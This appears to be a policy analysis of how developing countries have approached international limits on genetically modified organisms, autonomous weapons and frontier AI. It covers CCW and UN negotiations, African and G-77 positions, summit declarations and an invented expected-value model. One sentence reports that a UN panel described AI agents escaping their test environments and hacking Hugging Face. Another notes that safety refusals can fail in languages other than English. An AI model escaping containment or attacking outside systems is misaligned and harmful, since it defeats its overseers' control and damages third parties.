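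Russia defended the arrangement in 2023, telling the General Assembly's committee that the CCW was the "only and best forum" and that talks there had to continue by consensus. It opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on development or use. It argued that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. The claim about errors is plausible for a gun that shoots down missiles, but harder to accept for a weapon that has to tell fighters from civilians in a town. Even if the weapons made fewer errors, it would still be unclear who is responsible for an unlawful killing.

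Producers reasonably defend consensus on the grounds that rules on weapons achieve little unless the states that have the weapons take part. The CCW's parties also reached consensus in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had put them into general use. Major powers could agree because they had little military need for such lasers, whereas many generals now expect autonomous drones to decide battles.

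### The Geneva conference of November 2026

An expert group spent three years preparing for the CCW's review conference in 2026. According to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's mandate was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it took longer. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

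The conference opened on 16 November. Speaking by video, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed starting negotiations.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and ABC News reports that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop the weapons. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and on the last night negotiators argued for hours over a few words.

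The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons within two years, by 2028. They did not decide whether to make it legally binding, which was the most important demand of the treaty's supporters.

Deen's headline called the attempt a dead end, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported a first step towards an agreement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". There was some progress, because the expert group had been asked only for the "elements" of an instrument, and governments have now agreed to work out the rules themselves. But the CCW cannot penalise anyone for missing the 2028 deadline, and the expert group had already missed its preferred one. Russia can also help write a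 text for two years and then refuse to make it binding.

### Moving the question to a majority vote

Treaty supporters can avoid a veto by going to the General Assembly. Each of its 193 members has one vote, and a two-thirds majority is enough even on important questions of peace and security. It also includes more than 60 states that have not joined the CCW. The 2024 resolution set up the first talks on autonomous weapons open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

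The General Assembly cannot ban a weapon by resolution, but it could call a conference to negotiate a treaty and let the conference adopt the text by vote. It did this for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Willing states can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 after CCW member states had failed to agree on a ban.

Supporters of the treaties banning landmines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons got stricter texts, but the main military powers stayed out. The nuclear ban had 74 parties by October 2025, none of which had nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the other two treaties.

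Such treaties can still affect countries that reject them. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them, partly because of the political climate. But the United States kept its stockpile and sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Parties can also leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

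Some developing countries dislike bypassing consensus. Cuba told the committee in 2023 that the General Assembly had adopted the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty by a "premature vote", and that the treaty favours arms exporters. Egypt objected that states had negotiated the landmine and cluster bomb treaties outside the UN. Both governments want limits on autonomous weapons, but they know that a majority could one day impose rules on weapons they need.

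So far, treaty supporters have used the General Assembly cautiously. Austria and its partners could probably have passed a stronger resolution in 2025 by a smaller majority, but they softened the text and kept a very large one. India switched its vote to yes, but the United States still switched from yes to no after a change of government. Stop Killer Robots was extremely disappointed that the resolution did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiations urgently.

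The New York talks in May 2025 drew only 96 states, about half the UN's membership, and Russia dismissed them as repeating familiar positions. Russia's judgement was self-serving, but the attendance suggests that many governments that vote for limits spend little diplomatic time on the subject.

Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to start a process outside the CCW. About 100 governments would be enough to negotiate a treaty among themselves. The treaty would bind only those that joined, so a country that refused to use autonomous weapons would still have to defend itself against a neighbour that used them.

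## What developing countries have asked for on advanced AI

Most developing countries want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but few have asked for binding limits on advanced AI in general. As a group, they have asked mainly for access to computing power, data, skills and money. Some have also called for limits on the most capable models, usually in documents that richer countries organised.

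### AI as a development issue

The broadest joint position is the G-77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva that July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It noted that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power, data, models and expertise, and warned that AI could widen inequalities.

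The group asked for four things: capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, with technology transfer and fair access to data; voluntary funding; a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships; and better coordination between UN bodies. It did not ask for a threshold, a ban or a pause. It described human oversight, transparency and safeguards as essential, but said that countries would need concrete support to put them into practice.

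Some members may want thresholds even though the group did not mention them, because a statement for more than 130 countries can include only what none of them strongly opposes. But the group also asked for respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", each government's freedom to choose its own rules. A binding limit on development would reduce that freedom.

The South Centre, a policy institute set up by developing countries' governments, gives a more specific reason for wanting access in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns that these countries could become dependent on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data. African negotiators had similar worries about foreign seed in the 1990s, so they sought a right to refuse it. With AI, most governments instead want to be able to build and adapt the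 technology themselves.

### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

African governments set out their priorities before the G-77 did. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy opens with AI's potential for Africa's economies and culture. Akana and King'ori report in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that the Union first held consultations to learn what Africans needed from AI and to make people aware of its risks.

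The plan runs from 2025 to 2030. *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists its aims as maximising benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, encouraging investment and promoting cooperation. Most of the risks it covers, such as bias, misuse of personal data and disinformation, come from systems already in use. It does not propose a level of capability or computing power at which a developer would have to stop.

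In April 2025 African leaders met in Kigali, Rwanda, and issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The NUS Centre for International Law's *CIL Newsletter April 2025* lists its main commitments, including training African researchers, building computing centres under African control, setting up an Africa AI Council and creating a $60 billion investment fund. Signatories also promised responsible national policies in line with the African Union's strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*.

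All or nearly all African countries supported the declaration, though reports differ on the exact number. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) gives 54 signatories, including the African Union itself, while *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (Werner, 2025) reports that all 55 members of the Union endorsed it.

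*Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025) reports that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, told the summit that Africa "must not be just a market for AI". A government with that ambition has to consider whether a limit on developers would one day apply to its own companies. The risk is remote for limits on only the largest models, which no African company trains, but real for licensing or testing rules that also cover smaller ones.

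Some requests concern both access to AI and its safety. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a scientific brief from the UN's AI panel found that AI models work far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa. A country would need computers, data and trained staff to test for this, so money for testing would improve both its access to AI and its protection from it.

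### What all UN members have agreed

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024. The United States drafted the March resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. China drafted the July resolution, on building AI capacity, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

In the March resolution, governments called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This limits only how people use AI. It would apply to a police system that unlawfully tracks a minority, but not to a laboratory that lawfully trains a very capable model. The July resolution deals with access and contains no comparable restriction.

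In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and to consider ways to fund capacity-building. The General Assembly set up both the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Their work excludes military AI, and the panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

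The panel's 40 experts produced their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In September 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how a group of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such evidence could persuade governments to support thresholds, but the panel cannot set them.

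Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the main themes as the AI divide, capacity, human rights, child protection and international cooperation. Countries are due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that several leaders in Geneva warned that companies were approaching AI that can improve itself, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to keep AI from crossing "dangerous thresholds". The only leader it identifies is the president of Ireland.

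### The Seoul promise to define severe risk

The clearest commitment that developing countries have made on AI thresholds dates from May 2024. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together on thresholds at which the risk from an AI system would count as severe. Such risks included a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help people make chemical or biological weapons.

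"The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ten G-77 members among the signatories: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico, which is not in the group, also signed. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

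The ministers promised to define thresholds but did not set any. They planned to develop proposals with companies, researchers and civil society in time for the next summit, in France, according to The Independent. A British minister said countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Governments did not keep to this plan. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that set no thresholds for severe risk. At least eight of the eleven developing countries that had signed in Seoul, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, signed it (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, so commitment to the Seoul plan had weakened among developed countries too. Several companies did more than governments and published their own thresholds, as they had promised in Seoul.

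India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. More than 80 governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. All of its commitments are voluntary. Most concern wider access to AI and its economic benefits, and none includes the Seoul thresholds.

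### Responses to the proposals to slow frontier AI

Governments considered limits on AI again in September 2026, after security incidents and calls from within the industry to slow development of the most advanced AI. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders signed. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before companies release a model, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

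Five signatories came from G-77 countries: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed while in office, so their signatures are good evidence of their governments' positions. Under the proposal, however, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states but would not oblige a company to stop. The leaders also wanted to avoid widening the gap in access to AI.

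According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers at the General Assembly that month mentioned AI, up from only five speakers four years earlier. Many asked for a share in the technology. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that show how much developing countries disagreed about limits on AI.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries or companies controlled a slowdown, they could keep their own lead and decide who else got access. A government with this worry might accept a limit that also widened access to the technology, or one that gave every state a say in how long it lasted.

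Nigeria had signed the Seoul statement, but in 2026 its vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used in war but stressed its value for health, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and proposed limited liability for companies that use AI agents. India defended each country's right to develop its own models.

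Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a fund for capacity-building and pointed to its cobalt, which is used in electronics. South Africa also mentioned Africa's minerals and asked for a role in writing the rules, though its president had just signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. These governments wanted a larger part in AI. They could still support limits, but their requests give little sign of how strict those limits would be.

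Barbados made a more specific demand in November, when it hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

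The kill switch is similar to an import control, so it would not stop an attack by a model running abroad. The demand for payment would also affect agents abroad, because a company that expected to pay for damage would have a reason to make its agents safer everywhere. But Barbados might be unable to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the country, as with damage from modified organisms.

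At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent evaluation of advanced models, and urged governments to develop it within a year. Participants also called for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said they had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

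### Access and limits compared

The table lists each document's offers or requests on access separately from its content on limits. "Developing countries" here means China, Mexico and the members of the G-77.

| Document | Date | Signatories or adopters | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Help to close digital divides | End the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
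| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including 11 developing countries | A wider share in AI's benefits | Work towards thresholds for severe risk |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Skills, technology and cooperation | No thresholds or pauses |
| African Union strategy | July 2024 | The Union's Executive Council, representing 55 states | Skills, data, computing and investment | General measures to reduce risk |
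| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Capacity-building and ways to pay for it | Human oversight, but no thresholds |
| Africa Declaration | April 2025 | Most African states and the African Union | Talent, data, computing and a $60 billion fund | Responsible national policies |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 governments and organisations | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Voluntary safety measures |
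| G-77 and China statement | July 2026 | The group, represented by Uruguay | Technology, finance, data and skills | Oversight and safeguards as principles |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 22 leaders, five of them from developing countries | Expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Mandatory testing, and a possible body to convene states at thresholds |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | November 2026 | Issued at a summit hosted by Barbados and the UN | Investment in AI capacity | Support at the summit for human control of frontier models |

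Only the Seoul statement and the September appeal refer to thresholds for advanced AI. Richer governments organised both, and few developing countries signed either. When developing countries drafted their own texts, they wrote more about access. This partly reflects the documents' purpose, since a continental development strategy would focus on development even if its drafters also favoured strict limits on foreign laboratories.

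### Individuals who asked for red lines

Some of the strongest demands for limits have come from people who do not represent a government. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the 2025 campaign for AI red lines at the UN, according to its press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed the campaign's call, CoinGeek reports. Their support widens the campaign's reach but does not commit the Philippines or Colombia to anything.

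Santos also chairs The Elders, a group of former leaders that has urged governments to close the gap between AI's abilities and the rules for it. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, joined that appeal, according to KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*. Thigo is a serving official, but his support for a private group's appeal is weaker evidence of Kenya's position than the Kenyan president's signature in September 2026. The Elders also wanted AI safety to include social, political and economic harm, a broader concern than thresholds for frontier models.

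Speaking for his government in 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that AI "applications without meaningful human control should be prohibited". The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* reports that Asif was especially concerned about military uses. His demand therefore fits Pakistan's support for a ban on autonomous weapons and should not count as a request to stop training advanced models.

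A regional position paper for Latin America and the Caribbean, hosted by Globethics (2026), calls for binding agreements and "clear red lines" against AI systems that are incompatible with human rights. It appears to come from civil society rather than from negotiations among the region's governments. Because its red lines concern rights, they might prohibit a surveillance system that falls well below any threshold for frontier AI.

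Research ICT Africa's *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025) also observes that ideas of AI risk vary between continents, and that developers' safety policies remain voluntary. The institute takes human control over superintelligence seriously and calls for decisive action. At least some scholars in developing countries, then, do not regard advanced AI as a distant or Western concern.

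### Public attitudes by region

People in many developing countries are more optimistic about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced economies. In earlier Ipsos polling, published in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, about 80% of Indonesians thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

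The regional pattern has exceptions. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, about the same share as in the United States and Italy. In South Korea, a rich country, only 16% were. National experience with technology probably matters as well as income.

These surveys do not show what limits people would accept on frontier AI. Someone who likes using a chatbot for homework may still want governments to stop companies from building a model that could help make a weapon. In the Melbourne study, 70% of people across all countries thought AI needed regulation, so people can be optimistic about AI and still support rules. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are more urban, educated and connected than the general population.

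Even a clear public preference might not decide a government's position. Americans are among the most worried about AI, yet in September 2026 a White House adviser told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. A developing country's foreign ministry may follow its regional bloc, protect a trade relationship or leave the subject to a technology ministry that wants investment, and few voters are likely to know what their delegates said.

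### Who takes part in the main safety bodies

Developing countries have had a small part in the bodies that test advanced AI and develop ways to judge its risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Kenya and Singapore were the only members from the G-77, and Kenya was the only one from Africa. The network shares research and testing methods, so countries outside it have less influence over how evaluators measure dangerous capabilities.

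Participation in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has been broader. Thirty countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. But most developing countries had nobody on the panel, and its members advised on the report and did not negotiate rules.

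In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven important AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them developing, had joined none. Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because nearly every African state had already backed a continental strategy or declaration. He probably meant international discussions outside the countries' own regions.

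Cost and expertise explain part of the absence. A safety institute needs computing power, engineers who could earn far more at an AI company, and access to unreleased models, which developers can refuse. The UN panel has a wider membership, but its experts do not represent governments. A developing country that wants to influence a threshold therefore needs people who can judge the technical evidence, which is one of the things the G-77 asked for in Geneva.

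## What the cases share and whether the pattern would carry over to AI thresholds

Developing countries won a right to refuse genetically modified crops and defended a moratorium on sterile seeds, but the African Group opposed a moratorium on gene drives. Most developing countries now want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but few have asked for a halt to advanced AI. The table compares the cases on factors that might explain these differences.

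| Case | Who makes it | Who expects the benefit | Who bears the harm | Capacity in developing countries | Allies of the developing countries | Decision rule | Form of limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified organisms, 1996–2000 | Companies in a few exporting countries | Exporters and some farmers | Farmers and wild plants in importing countries | Very low in most | The EU, on precaution | Consensus | Import control | Binding right to refuse |
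| Terminator seeds, 1998–2006 | A few seed companies and the US government | Seed companies | Farmers who save seed | Low | Norway, later Austria | Consensus | Moratorium | Kept, but not binding |
| Liability, 2004–2010 | The same companies, and growers | Exporters and growers | Farmers and local biodiversity | Low in most | Norway, on strict liability | Consensus | Duty to repair damage | Binding but narrow |
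| Gene drives, 2016–2018 | Research groups, some with African partners | People exposed to malaria | Ecosystems and neighbouring countries | Growing but uneven | Canada and New Zealand, against a moratorium | Consensus | Proposed moratorium | Conditions on release |
| Synthetic biology, 2010–2026 | Laboratories and companies in many countries | Patients, industry and researchers | Depends on the product | Uneven | Rich countries on both sides | Consensus | Proposed moratorium, later expert assessment | Calls for precaution |
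| Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026 | Military powers, including some developing countries | Armies that have them | Civilians and weaker armies | Low in most | Austria | Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York | Bans on some weapons, rules for the rest | Talks until 2028 |
| Advanced AI, 2024–2026 | A few companies, many of them American | Most countries, very unequally | Possibly everyone | Very low for testing the largest models | Finland and Norway, for some leaders | None agreed | Proposed thresholds | Voluntary promises |

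Only the Protocol and its liability supplement are binding, and Falkner (2000) considered the Protocol in many ways an inconclusive compromise between exporters and importers. No leading producer in these cases has accepted a binding limit on what it may develop.

### Five explanations and the cases against them

Development status is the weakest explanation, because developing countries were not consistently cautious. The African Group opposed the gene drive moratorium, India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and Argentina, Chile and Uruguay sided with the exporters in the Protocol talks. Norway, one of the world's richest countries, often wanted stricter rules than many poor countries did.

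Trade interests explain the Protocol talks well, since countries that exported crops opposed broad import controls. They seem not to explain why Argentina and Uruguay helped to defend the moratorium on terminator seeds. The explanation still works if what matters is who sells the restricted technology, since Argentina sold soybeans but would have bought the sterile seed. Even this version does not explain the dispute over gene drives, which nobody was exporting. It also does not easily explain why Pakistan, which makes armed drones, wants a ban on autonomous ones.

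Expected benefit fits more of the cases. African governments hoped that gene drives would save children from malaria, and they had no comparable hopes for sterile seeds or autonomous weapons. But several decisions count against it. Zambia refused genetically modified maize during a food shortage, even when it was milled, and Burkina Faso closed a malaria project despite having many malaria cases. South Africa, which has little malaria, helped present the African Group's position on gene drives, while Madagascar, where malaria is common, reportedly wanted a moratorium. A country's benefit is also hard to define when its people disagree about it, as Kenyans have over modified maize.

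Outside funding has supported both strict African biosafety laws and gene drive research. But the African Group asked for a stricter Protocol than European governments wanted, and Burkina Faso shut down a gene drive project it had hosted for years. Funding probably has more effect on which experts attend a meeting and how well they prepare than on what their governments want.

European support largely decided which of the developing countries' demands survived in the Protocol, but it explains less well why they made those demands. The main case against this explanation is the terminator moratorium, because Malaysia, speaking for the developing countries, led its defence in 2006. Europe could become an ally on AI too. South Centre's *The AI Race* (2025) contrasts the EU's risk-based rules with the largely deregulatory approach of the United States. But the EU's own compute threshold requires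 safeguards, not a halt, so European support might secure only that kind of rule.

Technical capacity affected how governments judged all of this. In *United States*, a chapter on the American part in the Protocol talks, Enright recalls that most developing countries had no experience with modern biotechnology. They felt ill-equipped to review it and feared that, without a treaty, irresponsible users would expose them to harm. In the Protocol's preamble, governments acknowledged the "limited capabilities of many countries, particularly developing countries".

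Some countries' interests changed as they built up their own research. *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025) attributes the Convention's weaker recent decisions mainly to shifting coalitions, which it traces to changes in the biotechnology economy. Brazil, China and India now have large biotechnology sectors. The EU, once the leading advocate of precaution, has been considering looser rules for some genome-edited crops.

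Expected benefit and a wish to keep control of the decision together best explain developing countries' positions in these cases. The Protocol protected that control, and a gene drive moratorium would have taken it away. Developing countries accepted common limits on terminator seeds, and most would accept them on autonomous weapons, but few expected to need either technology.

### A worked example with invented numbers

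A government that considered only expected results would favour a limit if the harm it avoided, *p* × *H* × *r*, exceeded the benefit it gave up, *B*. Here *p* is the chance of the harm without the limit, *H* is the size of the harm, and *r* is the share of it that the limit would prevent. *B* should already allow for the chance that the technology fails.

A hypothetical country has many small farms, a heavy malaria burden and no large AI company. The numbers below are invented and their units are arbitrary.

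| Limit (all numbers invented) | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Share prevented | Harm avoided | Benefit given up | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse modified maize | 10% | 300 | 80% | 24 | 10 | For |
| Moratorium on malaria gene drives | 5% | 400 | 100% | 20 | 150 | Against |
| Halt to AI training above a threshold | 1% | 10,000 | 80% | 80 | 60 | For |
| The same halt, with a lower estimate of the risk | 0.5% | 10,000 | 80% | 40 | 60 | Against |
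| The same halt, with a major producer outside it | 1% | 10,000 | 40% | 40 | 60 | Against |
| The same partial halt, with guaranteed access to permitted AI | 1% | 10,000 | 40% | 40 | 30 | For |

The country can reject the maize and want the gene drive without changing its attitude to risk. It rejects the maize because it fears losing export sales and local varieties, and because few of its farmers could afford the seed. It wants the gene drive because a 30% chance of a benefit worth 500 has an expected value of 150, far more than the expected damage.

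On AI, the country's position depends on figures that nobody knows well. It switches from opposing the full halt to supporting it when its estimate of the risk passes 0.75%. At that level the expected loss is 75 (0.75% of 10,000), and the halt prevents 80% of it, or 60, which equals the benefit the country gives up. Two governments with the same interests could easily hold estimates on either side of that threshold. The position also depends on whether the main producers join the halt and whether the agreement offers something to replace the lost benefit.

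Uncertainty about the risk makes a precautionary rule harder to apply. Suppose the country's scientists can say only that the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 2%. The full halt then avoids an expected harm of between 8 and 160. Under the weak form of precaution, the government cannot cite this uncertainty as a reason not to act, but it still has to choose a figure. Under the strong form, the AI developer would have to show that the true figure was low.

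The example also helps explain why a right to refuse is easier to agree on than a moratorium. Suppose a neighbouring country faces the same risk from modified maize but would gain 40 from growing it. It would lose 16 on balance by keeping the maize out, so it lets the maize in. It loses nothing under a right to refuse, because it need not use that right, but a common ban would leave it 16 worse off. Both countries can therefore support the right, but only the first would support the ban.

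Governments do not calculate like this. Ministries disagree, delegates follow their bloc, and a president may care more about independence from a foreign company than about these totals. Accounting for South Africa's position on gene drives would require an extra term for scientific ambition. An expected total also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a near-certain modest loss, which many people would reject if the catastrophe were irreversible.

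### What scholars have taken from biosafety

Biosafety treaties are an uncommon model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for international AI institutions and lists the precedents scholars use, including civil aviation, climate science, the particle physics laboratory CERN, financial standards and arms control, but not biosafety. The few writers who have compared biosafety with AI draw different lessons from it.

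In 2013 Wilson, a lawyer, published the most detailed assessment of whether the Convention and the Protocol could prevent a disaster from an engineered organism. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* concludes that they could not. The Protocol mostly regulates movement across borders, while the dangerous work usually takes place in a laboratory within one country. Countries must notify others of an escape, but the notice may come too late to help. Each government also decides for itself which risks are acceptable, even though one country's mistake could harm all the others.

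Wilson therefore proposes a new treaty that would oblige governments to take precautions with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson's example of such a duty comes from the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires parties to act in a species' best interest when they are uncertain about its status. Under the new treaty, a body of experts would decide when there were "reasonable grounds for concern". That finding would trigger common restrictions, and a developer who wanted to continue would have to rebut it.

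Under Wilson's treaty, if nobody could estimate a risk, the experts would look for affordable steps against the worst outcome, such as an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. The treaty comes close to setting an AI threshold, because an expert finding would trigger the same duties everywhere. But it would take away the national discretion that developing countries won in the Protocol, so their support for the Protocol is poor evidence that they would support Wilson's treaty.

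Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine framework conventions, in which governments first accept broad duties and then add detailed protocols. They cite the Convention on Biological Diversity as an example of a treaty with a standing conference of parties. Vague duties are easier to accept, so more states join, and the conference gives them a place in later negotiations. They also discuss drawbacks.

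Delay is a serious problem for AI limits. The Cartagena Protocol took effect 11 years after governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity, and on the same schedule an AI treaty would take 11 years to bring its first detailed limits into force. Governments can avoid some of this delay by putting urgent rules in the first treaty. According to Villalobos and Maas, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this for transport and left liability for later.

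Other comparisons deal with politics or domestic law. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, whose subtitle calls them "a precautionary tale" for AI governance, notes that both technologies came largely from American companies and promised great benefits. Most scientists thought modified organisms were safe, while some commentators warned of a planet-wide catastrophe. Yusoff compares a gene technology statute with the EU's AI Act to find lessons for Australia, including what should trigger regulation. That question is useful to anyone writing a threshold, but the Convention lacks the regulator that a domestic law has.

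In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the first safety guidelines for genetic engineering, which IISD describes as an early application of precaution. AI researchers and companies followed this example in 2017, meeting at Asilomar and naming a set of AI principles after it. Critics object that this approach lets experts and industry set the agenda with little public involvement. After the 1975 meeting, developing countries demanded a biosafety treaty because they wanted governments, including their own, to make such decisions.

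### Three treaty tools and one AI threshold

Suppose governments want every developer to stop training a model once it can carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and to resume only after regulators approve the safeguards. A company in one country has a model that is about to cross this threshold, and a second country, which has no AI industry, wants protection. The second country could try any of the three tools that governments used for modified organisms.

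#### Import refusal

Under an AI version of advance informed agreement, a company would ask an importing country for permission to offer its model there. If the country refused, training would continue abroad, not directly affected by the refusal. If the company used the finished model only inside its own offices, the procedure would never begin, because nothing would cross a border.

If the company sells access over the internet, the refusing country can order it to block local customers. Banks, hospitals and ministries would probably obey the ban, so they would not come to depend on a model that nobody had tested for them. Some individuals would get around the block by disguising their location.

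Downloadable models are harder to refuse, because there may be no exporter to notify anyone, and deleting the original file would not remove the copies.

Refusing a model does not protect a country from a criminal who uses it in a third country to attack the refusing country's power grid. In the invented example, the expected harm is 100 (1% of 10,000). If keeping out all foreign AI prevented only 5% of that harm, the country would avoid a harm of 5. It might give up benefits worth 200, because it would lose ordinary AI tools as well as the dangerous model.

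Refusal could work indirectly if enough countries with large markets acted together, because a company that expected to lose most of its foreign customers might stop before the threshold. But those governments would have to coordinate, which import controls normally let them avoid, and refusal would not deter a company whose main customer was its own government.

#### A moratorium by consensus

A moratorium on training could prevent every later step. But the company's government can block it under consensus rules or stay outside the treaty, as the United States has done with the Convention.

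The moratorium on terminator seeds relied on the permits that companies need for field trials of modified crops. Few governments that agreed to an AI threshold could enforce it the same way, because few require a similar permit for training an AI model.

Developing countries might have to write new kinds of law before they could adopt AI thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only a handful of jurisdictions have prohibitions based on a system's capability. Some of the places it surveys, including Chile, Peru and Singapore, use only absolute bans, while others permit an activity under conditions. According to the survey, an agreement that takes one of these forms would be hard to implement in a country that uses the other.

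Somebody must also decide when a model has reached the threshold. The COP never appointed anyone to make that kind of decision about terminator seeds, and it didn't need to because no company was ready to plant them. An AI company might reach a threshold within one training run, so regulators would have to test the model during training, and the results could be disputed.

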